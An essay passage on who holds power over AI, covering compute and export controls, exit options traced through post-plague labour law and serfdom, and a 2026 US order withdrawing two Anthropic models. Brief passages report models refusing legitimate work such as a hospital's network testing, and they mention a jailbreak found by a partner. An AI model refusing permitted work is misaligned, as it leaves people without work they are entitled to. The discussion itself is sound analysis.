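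Know-how takes longer to copy, and Huawei's AI chips have come into use gradually. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek still generated most of its models' output on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. In October 2025, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reported that Chinese chips had begun to run popular models and were starting to train some. By December 2026, DeepSeek said Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

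Running a finished model is easier than training one, because a company can split the work among many weaker chips that exchange little data. Claims about training therefore deserve more caution. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. Huawei has entered the market as a rival chip supplier but has not yet relieved the shortage. In September 2026 it put off selling its chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded supply, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

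Full automation would loosen some of these limits more than others. If AI systems could do the work of ASML's and TSMC's engineers, a rival might need far less time to catch up. Robots could also build factories and power stations faster than people do. But automation could not make a town in Ohio accept a data centre, so sites and permits could become the main limit as the others loosen, although a legislature can remove that limit with a single vote. Energy is in between, because people can generate much more of it, but only where they have permission to build power plants.

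### Access and the rent it earns

Even a temporary shortage gives power to whoever decides which customers to serve. Suppose an online shop pays a cloud company £1 million a year and would lose £20 million in sales during the three months it would need to move elsewhere. The cloud company's accounts show only the £1 million, but the shop would give up a great deal to avoid being cut off. The company could ask for something other than money, such as the shop's customer data or a promise not to work with a rival.

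Export controls separate income from control on a larger scale. Nvidia's shareholders are entitled to what its chips earn, but the American government can forbid sales to willing Chinese buyers. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Washington's decision on whether to allow such a sale could therefore make a difference of two or three years of manufacturing to China, and the price of the chips would be a poor measure of that decision's value.

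Governments have already used this kind of control to bargain. According to SemiAnalysis, Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to get China to restart shipments of materials that other supply chains depend on. Each side controlled something that the other wanted and could not simply buy on the open market. The American government can also order a company to withdraw a finished model, regardless of who owns the chips it runs on.

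The risk that a foreign government will cut off supply is a reason to build an alternative, even one that loses money. Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's and use more electricity for the same work, so a Chinese company with free access to both would often choose Nvidia. But a company that can run its models on Huawei chips can keep serving its customers if the US government stops the next shipment of Nvidia chips.

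## Exit and the lesson of labour shortage after the Black Death

A Chinese company that can run its models on Huawei's chips has less to fear from an American export ban, even if it uses Nvidia's chips every day. The economist Albert Hirschman described this kind of advantage in 1970. People who are unhappy with a firm, a union or a country can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Being unable to do either is a sign of oppression, according to Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*.

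In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled that he had treated exit as generally free, except for people who feel loyal, and voice as requiring time, effort and perhaps money. Exit is free for a shopper who changes brands of toothpaste, but not for a medieval peasant whose lord might send men after anyone who left, or for a company that has rebuilt its business around one AI supplier. The ability to leave also helps people who stay, because a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave.

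### What a fallback is worth

Suppose a worker and an employer together produce 100. If they parted, the worker could earn 30 elsewhere, while the employer would have nobody to do the job and get nothing. Together they therefore make 70 more than they would apart. If they split that gain equally, the worker receives 65 (30 plus 35) and the employer 35.

Now the employer buys a machine that could produce 60 without the worker. The gain from working together shrinks to 100 − 30 − 60 = 10, and each side gets half of it. The worker receives 35 and the employer 65. The worker's pay has fallen by almost half, even though the worker is as productive as before and the employer may never switch the machine on. If the machine could produce 70, the worker would get 30, which is no better than leaving. If it could produce more than 70, the employer would rather work alone.

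For any pair of fallbacks that leaves something to gain, the worker's pay is

w = 50 + ½(f − k)

where f is the worker's fallback and k is the employer's. Pay depends only on the difference between them. If both rise by 10, nothing changes, so a richer economy does not by itself give everyone more bargaining power. That is why good exit options stay scarce.

The formula also shows why an employer might spend money to make leaving harder. In the original example, if guards on the road reduce the worker's fallback from 30 to 10, pay falls from 65 to 55. The employer gains as long as the guards cost less than 10, even though they produce nothing.

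### England tries to stop its workers leaving

The Black Death killed around half of England's people in 1348 and 1349, and plague returned several times. Bailey (2025), in *The implementation of national labour legislation in England after the Black Death*, puts the population at about 5.5 million in the mid-1340s and 2.5 million in the mid-1370s. The farmland remained, so landowners who once had plenty of underemployed labourers now had to compete for them. Labourers had better alternatives if they refused an offer, because other farms were short of workers too.

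Edward III's government tried to push wages back down with an emergency ordinance in June 1349, while the plague was still killing people. Parliament strengthened it in February 1351. The preamble to *The Statute of Labourers, 1351* records the Commons' complaint that servants refused to work for less than two or three times their old wages.

The Statute set pay back to its 1346–7 level. A mower could take no more than 5 pence an acre, and a master carpenter no more than 3 pence a day. Farm servants had to hire themselves out by the year or another customary term, not by the day. If the village where they had spent the winter had work for them at the legal wage, they could not leave to work elsewhere in summer. Sheriffs had to arrest labourers who fled to another county. The Statute restricted voice as well as exit, since anyone who encouraged labourers to resist it faced severe punishment.

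The legal limit on wages did not hold them down for long. According to Bailey, money wages rose by more than half between the early 1340s and the early 1370s. Court records from Lincolnshire suggest how this happened. In 1373 three men took 8 pence an acre for mowing instead of 5. In 1374 Alice Redhed left a job at the legal wage to work outside the town for more. The same year, John Gale lured a servant away from Walter Hardegray with a yearly wage of one mark, plus food and other goods. Gale's case is the most revealing because he was an employer. Employers as a group wanted low wages, but any one of them who was short of workers could gain by paying more.

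The government had very few officials of its own, so it relied on unpaid jurors and constables to report their neighbours. At first they had an incentive to do so, because fines could reduce the tax their community owed. The government withdrew this incentive in the late 1350s, and enforcement weakened at about the same time.

Bailey also checked how often local courts used the Statute. Surviving records from eight manors (estates whose lords ran their own courts) show no public prosecutions under it at seven of them in the second half of the century. At the eighth, Brandon in Suffolk, the court fined 13 people for leaving during the harvest, 11 of them in a single case in 1396. Royal justices were more active and collected over £84 in fines at Colchester in 1352, but the town's own court recorded only five cases in the 12 years Bailey sampled. Since lords and merchants ran these local courts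 and needed labour themselves, they seem to have been less united behind the law than historians used to think.

### Why scarce workers became serfs in the east

Serfs were peasants who owed their lord labour or payments and could not move freely. Serfdom faded in England and much of western Europe between 1300 and 1500, but in most of central and eastern Europe it survived and grew harsher. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022) find a similar split in incomes, which rose after the plague but stayed high only in some parts of Europe. A shortage of workers cannot by itself explain why serfdom faded in some regions and grew harsher in others.

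The economist Evsey Domar thought scarce labour was a reason for serfdom. In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), he argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work cannot all exist together. Suppose a family can grow 20 sacks of grain a year on an empty plot that costs nothing. It will not work for a landowner for less, so if the landowner's fields are no better than the empty plot, the landowner gets no rent. But if the government takes away the family's right to move, and the family can survive on 10 sacks, the landowner can keep the other 10.

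Domar's main example was Russia. From the late 15th century Moscow fought long wars and could not pay for its armies from taxes alone, so it gave its soldiers estates to support them. After Moscow began to conquer the Volga in 1552, peasants left the central regions for the new land. The soldiers also lost workers to great landowners who could offer better terms. Under pressure from the soldiers, the government gradually restricted the peasants' right to move. Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. Even in the 19th century, Russian writers described a landowner's standing by the number of "souls" (registered male peasants) he or she owned.

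*Contagious Coercion* (2023) attributes to Domar the claim that the Black Death caused eastern serfdom, but Domar's paper explains the Russian case by war and migration. Domar admitted that the theory was "of little value" for England after the plague. One possible explanation was that English landowners were divided, since those who had lost the most workers gained from letting peasants move. Domar also wondered whether landowners had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but legal wool exports fell by 27% between 1350 and 1400.

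### A model of coercion

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, showed how the same shortage could free workers in one place and bind them in another. In their model, a lord first decides how much to spend on coercion, which they call "guns" but which also covers guards, friendly courts and the confiscation of identity papers. A worker who rejects the lord's terms gets u − g, where u is the value of the life the worker could escape to and g is the harm the lord can do to a worker who leaves. The lord therefore only has to offer terms worth u − g.

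The worker then decides how hard to work, which determines a, the chance of a good harvest. The lord pays a wage only if the harvest is good, so an extra unit of coercion saves one unit of wages with probability a. The lord therefore adds coercion until

cost of one more unit of coercion = a

If the chance of a good harvest is 0.8, another unit of coercion saves the lord 0.8 on average, and he will buy it if it costs less than that. If the chance is only 0.4, it saves half as much. Lords who want more effort therefore use more coercion.

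In the model, a lord uses less force on workers who have somewhere better to go. Getting a lot of effort from them is expensive, so the lord settles for less. They then have fewer good harvests and earn wages less often, so the lord has less to save by coercing them.

A labour shortage makes grain more expensive because fewer people grow it, so a worker's effort is worth more to the lord and coercion becomes more profitable. But towns are short of workers too and raise their wages, which makes escape more attractive and coercion less profitable. The outcome depends on the gap between what a good harvest is worth to the lord and what the worker could earn elsewhere.

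Suppose before the plague a good harvest is worth 100 and a worker could earn 40 in town, so the gap between the two is 60. In the west, the harvest's value rises to 120 and the town wage to 80. The gap shrinks to 40, and coercion declines. In the east, buyers abroad push the harvest's value to 130, but towns are few and weak, so the town wage rises only to 50. The gap grows to 80, and lords coerce more. These numbers are invented, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky think something like this plausibly happened, since western Europe was buying a lot of eastern grain and the east had few strong towns.

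The model takes the cost of coercion as given, though much of that cost depends on the state. English law favoured employers after 1351, but the government could not get runaways returned cheaply. Neither Domar nor Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain why only some governments could do this.

Klein and Ogilvie (2018), in *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, tested the theory on more than 11,000 villages in 18th-century Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. Studying one country kept national politics roughly constant. They found that lords demanded more forced labour in villages with more land per household. In most villages, 10% more land per household went with 2–3.4% more forced labour by people alone and 5–10% more by people working with animals. The effect weakened where labour was extremely scarce, because serfs needed most of their time to survive.

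Nearby towns gave the serfs almost no protection. If anything, forced labour was slightly heavier near them. Bohemian towns restricted the rural crafts and trades that competed with their own citizens, so a serf who lived close to one might still have nowhere to go. In 1750, 7% of people in European societies with serfdom lived in towns of more than 5,000, compared with 17–19% in societies without it. Serfdom may have kept the towns small by stopping people from moving there, so we cannot tell from these figures whether serfdom or small towns came first.

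Labour shortage made workers more valuable in both eastern and western Europe, but they benefited only where they could leave to work for someone else. Elsewhere, it gave lords more reason to keep them from leaving.

### When nobody needs the workers

Domar also argued that when population growth makes labour so plentiful that free workers earn barely enough to live on, a slave costs hardly less than a hired hand and is more trouble. Owning people then becomes pointless, and "they become free provided they stay poor". Full automation could have a similar effect. The owner of a robot factory would have no reason to stop people from leaving, or to make concessions if they threatened to leave.

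Several writers worry that governments would then lose interest in their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve people partly because people vote, but also because states have needed their work, taxes and military service. A state that wanted skilled workers had to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines did the work and the policing, elections might continue, but governments would have less to fear from ignoring the results. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil and can more easily neglect their citizens.

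The Intelligence Curse, a series of online essays, attributes states' growing concern for people to moral change, greater wealth and self-interest. AI would provide more wealth, but it would remove the self-interest, because a free and educated population would no longer make a state more competitive. The series gives a richer, more unequal Norway as its best case. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, but it still depends on its workers for most of what it produces, so it does not show what happens when a state can do without them.

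Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a worst case in which the rich no longer need anyone else. Even powerful feudal lords needed stewards, butchers and blacksmiths to feed them and run their estates. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars to strangers, pays taxes and spends some of the profit on cooks and cleaners. With advanced robots, it could convert the factory to make machines that grow its food and run its house. It would then have few customers or employees and make hardly any taxable transactions. Carvalho expects such families to see no reason to pay for a universal basic income.

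*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that all of this assumes AI keeps improving without interruption. The full automation scenario rests on the same assumption, so the more useful objections are about what people would do after full automation.

### Pensioners and other people who do not work

Trammell and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, observe that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to elderly, disabled and destitute people, so support does not depend only on the value of people's work. They explain how these transfers could continue even if all the taxpayers were rich owners of machines. Each owner would keep paying tax because the others would fund the courts and inspectors that catch anyone who evades it. But they accept that a shock, or a new agreement among the rich, could end this arrangement. Their most drastic safeguard is a switch that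 lets citizens turn off some of the machines, as workers on strike withhold their labour.

In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht describes three views of what protects people. On the "thin veneer" view, welfare and democracy depend on people's leverage and would vanish with it. On the "deep utopia" view, people have become steadily more generous as they have grown richer and would share an abundance of goods. Leicht prefers a "thick veneer" view, in which institutions outlast the leverage behind them for some time and then decay. Taxpayers accept welfare partly because they can imagine needing it themselves, but people who have never worked or feared losing a job might come to see recipients as freeloaders.

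Leicht gives American foreign aid as an example of how this could end. The aid cost the richest country in history relatively little and, by many reports, did a lot of good, but the United States still cut it. The recipients had no vote there and nothing to withhold. The low cost of supporting everyone is therefore not enough to ensure that it happens.

Pensioners are in a much better position. They vote, most of them worked for decades, and younger taxpayers hope to live long enough to draw a pension themselves. Rich countries also support people with severe lifelong disabilities, which is a harder test because few taxpayers expect to join them. These cases count strongly against the thin veneer view. But we can't infer from them what would happen if most of the population depended on transfers, because the people who pay today are numerous and still need one another's work.

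Leicht's argument about repair seems stronger than the prediction of decay. If a government cut pensions today, workers could strike until it restored them. After full automation, people could still vote and protest, but they would have no labour to withhold. A consumer boycott would not help much either, because people who live on transfers would be spending money that the payer could keep.

### Leaving an AI supplier

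Businesses could also lose their exit options well before full automation. Carvalho describes a hold-up problem, in which a supplier raises its price once a customer can no longer manage without it. Suppose a firm and its AI supplier earn 100 together, and they split equally whatever exceeds the total they could earn separately. The supplier would earn nothing alone. While the firm still has staff who could do the work, it could earn 70 alone, so it keeps 85 and the supplier gets 15. After the firm has dismissed the staff, it could earn only 10 alone, so it keeps 55 and the supplier gets 45 for the same service.

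A downloadable, or open-weight, model gives the firm another option. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The developer cannot cut off access to that copy or raise its price. If a downloadable model raised the firm's fallback to 80, the firm would keep 90 even if it went on using the closed model. The firm would still need chips or a cloud company to run the downloadable model, and changing cloud companies has its own costs.

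The value of this exit depends on how far downloadable models trail closed ones. A firm that uses AI to sort invoices would probably be content with last year's best model, but a bank defending its network against attackers who use the newest models might not be.

Carvalho thinks cheap downloadable models could take away much of the leading companies' power. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open model that matched leading American ones at lower cost and with less computing power than people had thought necessary. If the most advanced AI became equally cheap, small organisations could run it on their own computers and every country could have its own system, so threats to cut off their access would have little force.

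That may not happen. Even if training a model is cheap, running it for demanding work may take a lot of computing power. Carvalho also expected the race between the United States and China to intensify, which could lead developers to stop publishing their models.

Customers could also become dependent on the applications built on the models. The biggest winners from the internet were platforms such as Google, Facebook and Amazon, rather than the equipment suppliers, such as Cisco, that people in the late 1990s expected to make enormous profits. Similarly, a firm could have a choice of several models but still find it hard to leave the application that runs its sales. A company that builds on a free model can become dependent on it too, especially if it counts on the developer to keep publishing better versions.

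### How exits close

Control over exit can become more concentrated even when no one is barred from leaving, most simply when the alternatives merge. If the only two employers in a town become one, a worker who leaves has nowhere else in town to apply, even if the number of jobs stays the same.

Alternatives can also stay separate and adopt the same terms. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model shows how much damage this does. Let γ be the chance that a worker who escapes ends up with another coercive employer, and let v be the wage in a free job. The value of escaping is then

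u = v − γg/(1 − γ)

With a free wage of 60 and coercion of 20, escape is worth 60 to a worker if no other employer is coercive, 40 if half are, and nothing if three-quarters are. The free jobs still pay 60, but the worker is less likely to find one. As the value of escape falls, each lord also has reason to use more coercion. Switching suppliers could likewise become less valuable to AI customers if the leading suppliers all raised their prices or demanded the same rights over customers' data. Carvalho thinks such collusion would be easier if the government limited the number of leading firms and exempted them from competition law.

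A government can also close an exit directly, as Moscow did when it ended the peasants' right to move. Carvalho warned in January 2025 that governments might restrict AI models for security reasons and so protect the leading companies from competition. Automation could also make emigration harder. The Intelligence Curse notes that countries admit immigrants largely because their work is valuable, so fewer countries might admit people whose work had lost its value.

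Rich people would probably keep more of their exit options. Carvalho reports that many high earners left France when it sharply raised its top tax rates in 2013, and that the government dropped the policy the next year. Money can buy some exits. A person with a year's savings can refuse a bad job, and a firm can keep a second AI supplier in reserve. Money helps less against a law that binds everyone, though a rich person may have a better chance of getting an exemption.

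Competition among the powerful can keep exit possible, as it did in England when employers like John Gale hired away their neighbours' servants. An AI developer that trails the leaders has a similar reason to publish its model, which can win users who would otherwise pay a rival. But if it caught up, it might prefer to charge for access, leaving customers who had relied on its free models with the last version it released.

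## The power to set rules and the June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

An AI company can cut off its customers, and a government can order it to do so. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced models, and within hours no customer anywhere could use them. The models became available again on 1 July. During the shutdown, Anthropic had the chips and electricity to run them but lacked permission.

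### A voluntary framework

The dispute goes back to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Because that skill helps both people who repair computer systems and people who break into them, Anthropic offered the model to about 50 vetted partners instead of the public. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) accepts that this may have been the responsible choice but objects that a private firm made it alone.

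President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before other outsiders received it. The developer and the government would together choose which "trusted partners" got access next.

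Under one of its clauses, the order does not create a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Just Security, a forum on law and national security, pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created one by order without authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, together with Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern. It also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably check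 users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, to whom the letter did not apply.

The two sides disagree about what led to this, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Sacks said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, a senior official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could find without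 a jailbreak.

Outsiders cannot determine whether security was the government's real reason without seeing its evidence. At the time, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which made its security explanation look weaker, especially as the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court. But within two weeks the government had also asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, so its concern probably went beyond one company.

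The legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department can tell a company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that Anthropic exports anything when someone in Paris types a question and reads the answer. The user never sees the model's weights or source code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply is probably that answers can be used for distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form as an export, even though a patient engineer can work out the source code from it.

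The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users from a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter's restrictions applied to foreigners of every nationality. Rozenshtein considers the government's legal theory plausible on its face, but notes that in January the House thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access.

### How the models came back

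On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Its letter said that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases, but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that there were around 20 at launch and that the government had to approve each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company agreed to the government's request as a short-term step, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. The government approved a broad launch on 8 July.

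OpenAI cooperated voluntarily, in that no law required it to. But suppose a month's delay would cost a developer $100 million and a forced withdrawal after launch would cost $1 billion. The developer should then accept the delay if it thinks refusing carries more than a 10% risk of a withdrawal. The threat works even if its legal basis is doubtful, because a court might take six months to overturn the order, and by then the developer would have lost most of the money. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the Anthropic order on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

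This is roughly why the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which rarely agrees with the progressive Center for American Progress, calls it "a licensing system in disguise". Both are probably right about how the system works now, though the threat may not explain everything OpenAI did. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, so its cooperation began before Anthropic received its letter.

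### What money could not buy and what remains secret

Anthropic was worth roughly $1 trillion at the time, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), but it could not pay to have the models back that weekend. It had to persuade officials and make commitments to them. A bank could not have bought access to Fable 5 either, even at ten times the usual price. Most customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models or a competitor's, so they lost only the difference in quality. Anthropic had no similar alternative, because an American company cannot change its government as easily as a customer changes its supplier.

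Much of what happened is still secret. Four members of Congress from both parties sent the Commerce Department a letter with twelve questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, what would persuade it to lift the controls, and who would decide. In July, the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

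Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and showed it to a few companies, but the White House does not plan to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, that it was still unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The public also does not know exactly what Anthropic promised.

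Secrecy gives officials more power. A developer that can read a rule can check whether a new model complies. If the threshold is classified, the developer has to ask officials, and it has little basis for complaint if they give a competitor a different answer.

### Why the last word stays scarce

On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable 5 should be available to foreigners. Only one of them could get its way, and that would have been true even if both had been a thousand times richer. Authority over a question is scarce because only one party can make the final decision.

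Machines could do much of the work of government, such as drafting statutes, checking permits and summarising evidence, in any quantity. But even if they wrote a thousand excellent drafts of a rule on AI exports, only one could become the rule in force.

A society can give more people the authority to veto things, but each new veto weakens everyone else's power to permit them. If five regulators would each approve 90% of new models, deciding independently, and all five must agree, only 59% of models get through (0.9⁵). A regulator that could once approve a model by itself no longer can, because any of the other four can block it.

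Having the final say over rules also gives little power if people ignore them, as many English employers ignored the legal limit on wages after the Black Death. Anyone who wants real authority over AI therefore needs a way to enforce rules as well as the right to make them.

### Law, contracts and trained-in rules

Someone who uses an AI model is subject to three layers of rules, each set by different people. The outermost is public law. Legislatures pass statutes, presidents and agencies add orders and regulations, and courts can strike these down. Citizens can vote, sue or complain to a representative, though not always in time. Rules that come from the executive alone can change quickly. For example, the Biden administration put model weights on the export control list, and the Trump administration took them off in 2025. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the Biden rule would have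 given the government a firmer basis for controlling the models themselves.

The supplier also writes its own terms of service and can usually amend them alone, and a customer who objects can only leave. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. It admitted that this had real downsides with customers, but they had no vote on it. A company can also appoint an independent body to review its decisions, as Facebook did in 2020 with its Oversight Board, which eventually received more than $200 million. But Stanger points out that in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's rules on speech without consulting or warning the board.

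The innermost layer consists of rules that a developer trains into the model. OpenAI publishes a description of the behaviour it wants, called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution for its Claude models, which include Fable and Mythos. Both documents set out whose instructions a model should follow when the developer, a business customer and a user want different things. Only the company that publishes each document can amend it.

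Developers also give a model written instructions at the start of each conversation, which they can change without retraining it. The programmer Simon Willison published Anthropic's instructions for Claude, which cover the events of June (Willison (2026)). They require Claude to confirm the suspension if asked, and to describe the export controls fairly without offering an opinion. The instructions seem reasonable, but it is striking that a party to a political dispute writes the rules for how an assistant used by millions of people describes that dispute.

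A law or contract forbids an action and threatens a penalty, whereas a trained-in rule can prevent the action altogether. It can also block actions that laws and contracts allow. For example, a hospital is entitled to test its own network for weaknesses, but the model may refuse to help because the request looks like an attack. OpenAI warned that GPT-5.6's safeguards would sometimes interfere with legitimate work in this way. The hospital can ask OpenAI to reconsider or try another supplier, but a court is unlikely to hear an appeal. If the hospital uses a downloadable model, it can protect its independence by retraining the model to drop the rule, but criminals can do the same retraining.

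### How authority over AI concentrates

A few companies supply most of the leading models, so anyone who can give those companies orders can reach nearly all the users. The Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the American developers with a clear lead. Anthropic said the June order recalled a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If thousands of small firms had supplied the models, the government would have had to send thousands of letters, and some firms would surely have fought or ignored theirs.

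A model also applies the same rules in every conversation. Judges in different counties interpret a law somewhat differently, so people can compare the results and notice when one approach is unfair. If a single model screens job applicants for ten thousand employers, a bad rule affects applicants to all of them, and there may be no other results to compare.

Enforcement used to require many people, such as the unpaid jurors behind England's wage law, and any of them could hesitate. OpenAI's process for GPT-5.6 hardly depends on people being willing to enforce the rules. One program checks the model's output as it appears. If it flags a possible serious violation, it can pause the output while a larger model reviews the conversation, and the system then withholds anything classified as forbidden. People still write the rules and review some accounts, but no one has to carry out the individual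 refusals. The June order did need human cooperation, though only from the managers of one company.

Emergency powers can also become permanent. American presidents have renewed the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. The Harvard Law Review essay considers whether the government could have acted against Anthropic under another emergency, which Trump declared in 2019 over foreign threats to communications technology. It concludes that this emergency would be an even worse fit, but the power was still available after seven years. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted only 18 days, but officials kept their influence over new releases after the controls ended.

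### Dividing authority

No single institution needs final authority over everything. A country can let a regulator decide which models are too dangerous, a court decide whether the regulator followed the law and a school board decide whether pupils may use AI for homework. Different governments can also set different rules. When the Trump administration pressed allies to cooperate on AI in the summer of 2026, the EU replied that its legislation was "not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Yet Europeans lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. A government that makes its own AI rules still cannot easily keep a service running when the supplier has to obey another government.

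American authority has gaps too. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the unpublished framework does not restrict open models already released and does not bind Chinese developers. A company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using its copy regardless of what the Commerce Department tells Anthropic.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave the best-known evidence that people can share authority successfully. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) described communities that had managed shared pastures and irrigation canals themselves for centuries. Many economists had assumed that villagers would ruin such resources unless the state took control or someone owned them privately. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, which was easy to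 check and hard to evade. Arrangements usually lasted when users could change the rules, monitors answered to the users, penalties started small, and higher authorities left the community free to organise itself. Shared resources often collapsed where these features were missing.

Stanger proposes something similar for AI. Public libraries and other local institutions would each run a small AI system trained on their own records, under a charter that expires unless the local board renews it. A library's system might answer questions about a century of land deeds and point readers to the right box in the archive. The systems would connect through open standards, so no company would control the whole network, and people could take their history with them when they switched providers. Stanger estimates that a founding group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1–1.5 billion over three years,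 and the full network $50–75 billion over five.

The most useful part of the plan is that users could take their history elsewhere, because even people who stay with a large company could then leave more easily. The local systems would give communities control over local questions, but the libraries would still need chips, and probably a base model that somebody else had trained. Stanger also wants users to prove who and where they are before they can use the most dangerous capabilities. Someone has to decide which capabilities those are, and a hundred library boards could hardly each decide for themselves, so the plan needs a final authority on that question as much as the present system does.

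### When one body should decide

Ostrom's villagers could see the pasture thinning and send fewer cows the next summer, but some mistakes with AI would give no such warning. The Brennan Center (2026) discusses the danger to payment networks, hospitals and telecommunications, and an attack on these would hurt people who had no part in deciding to release the model. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that no one can reliably undo the release of a downloadable model.

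Under these conditions, dividing authority can make everyone less safe. Suppose ten developers independently decide whether to publish a model that would let anyone shut down a power grid, and each has a 95% chance of correctly deciding not to. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A single regulator with the same judgement would have a 5% chance of wrongly allowing publication. Dividing authority helps when the model is harmless, because a single regulator could wrongly block it for everyone, whereas at least one of ten independent developers would almost certainly release it.

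So the case for a central decision is strongest where the harm would be severe, widespread and hard to reverse, and it does not extend to most uses of AI. Many critics of the June order accept this. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process based in law and technical facts. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, as long as it had to disclose the restriction, courts could review it and Congress could possibly override it.

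Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, adds that the government lacks proportionate remedies. If a tester found a jailbreak, for example, such remedies would let the government require a repair within a week or limit only the model's hacking abilities, and save a full withdrawal for the worst cases.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested in July that developers should submit their models to a new standards body, similar to the one American brokerage firms pay for. Models would eventually have to pass its tests before release. Stanger thinks this would be far better than case-by-case intervention, but expects a body funded by the industry to end up like Facebook's board. A regulator that depends on the White House could be just as unreliable if it favoured the president's friends. Courts and legislatures can guard against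 both problems only if they know the rules and can act before a temporary ban does its damage. In June 2026, the four members of Congress asked for answers within eight days, and on the last of those days the Commerce Department was still deciding which organisations could have Mythos 5 back.

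## The power to shape wants and the persuasion experiments of 2026

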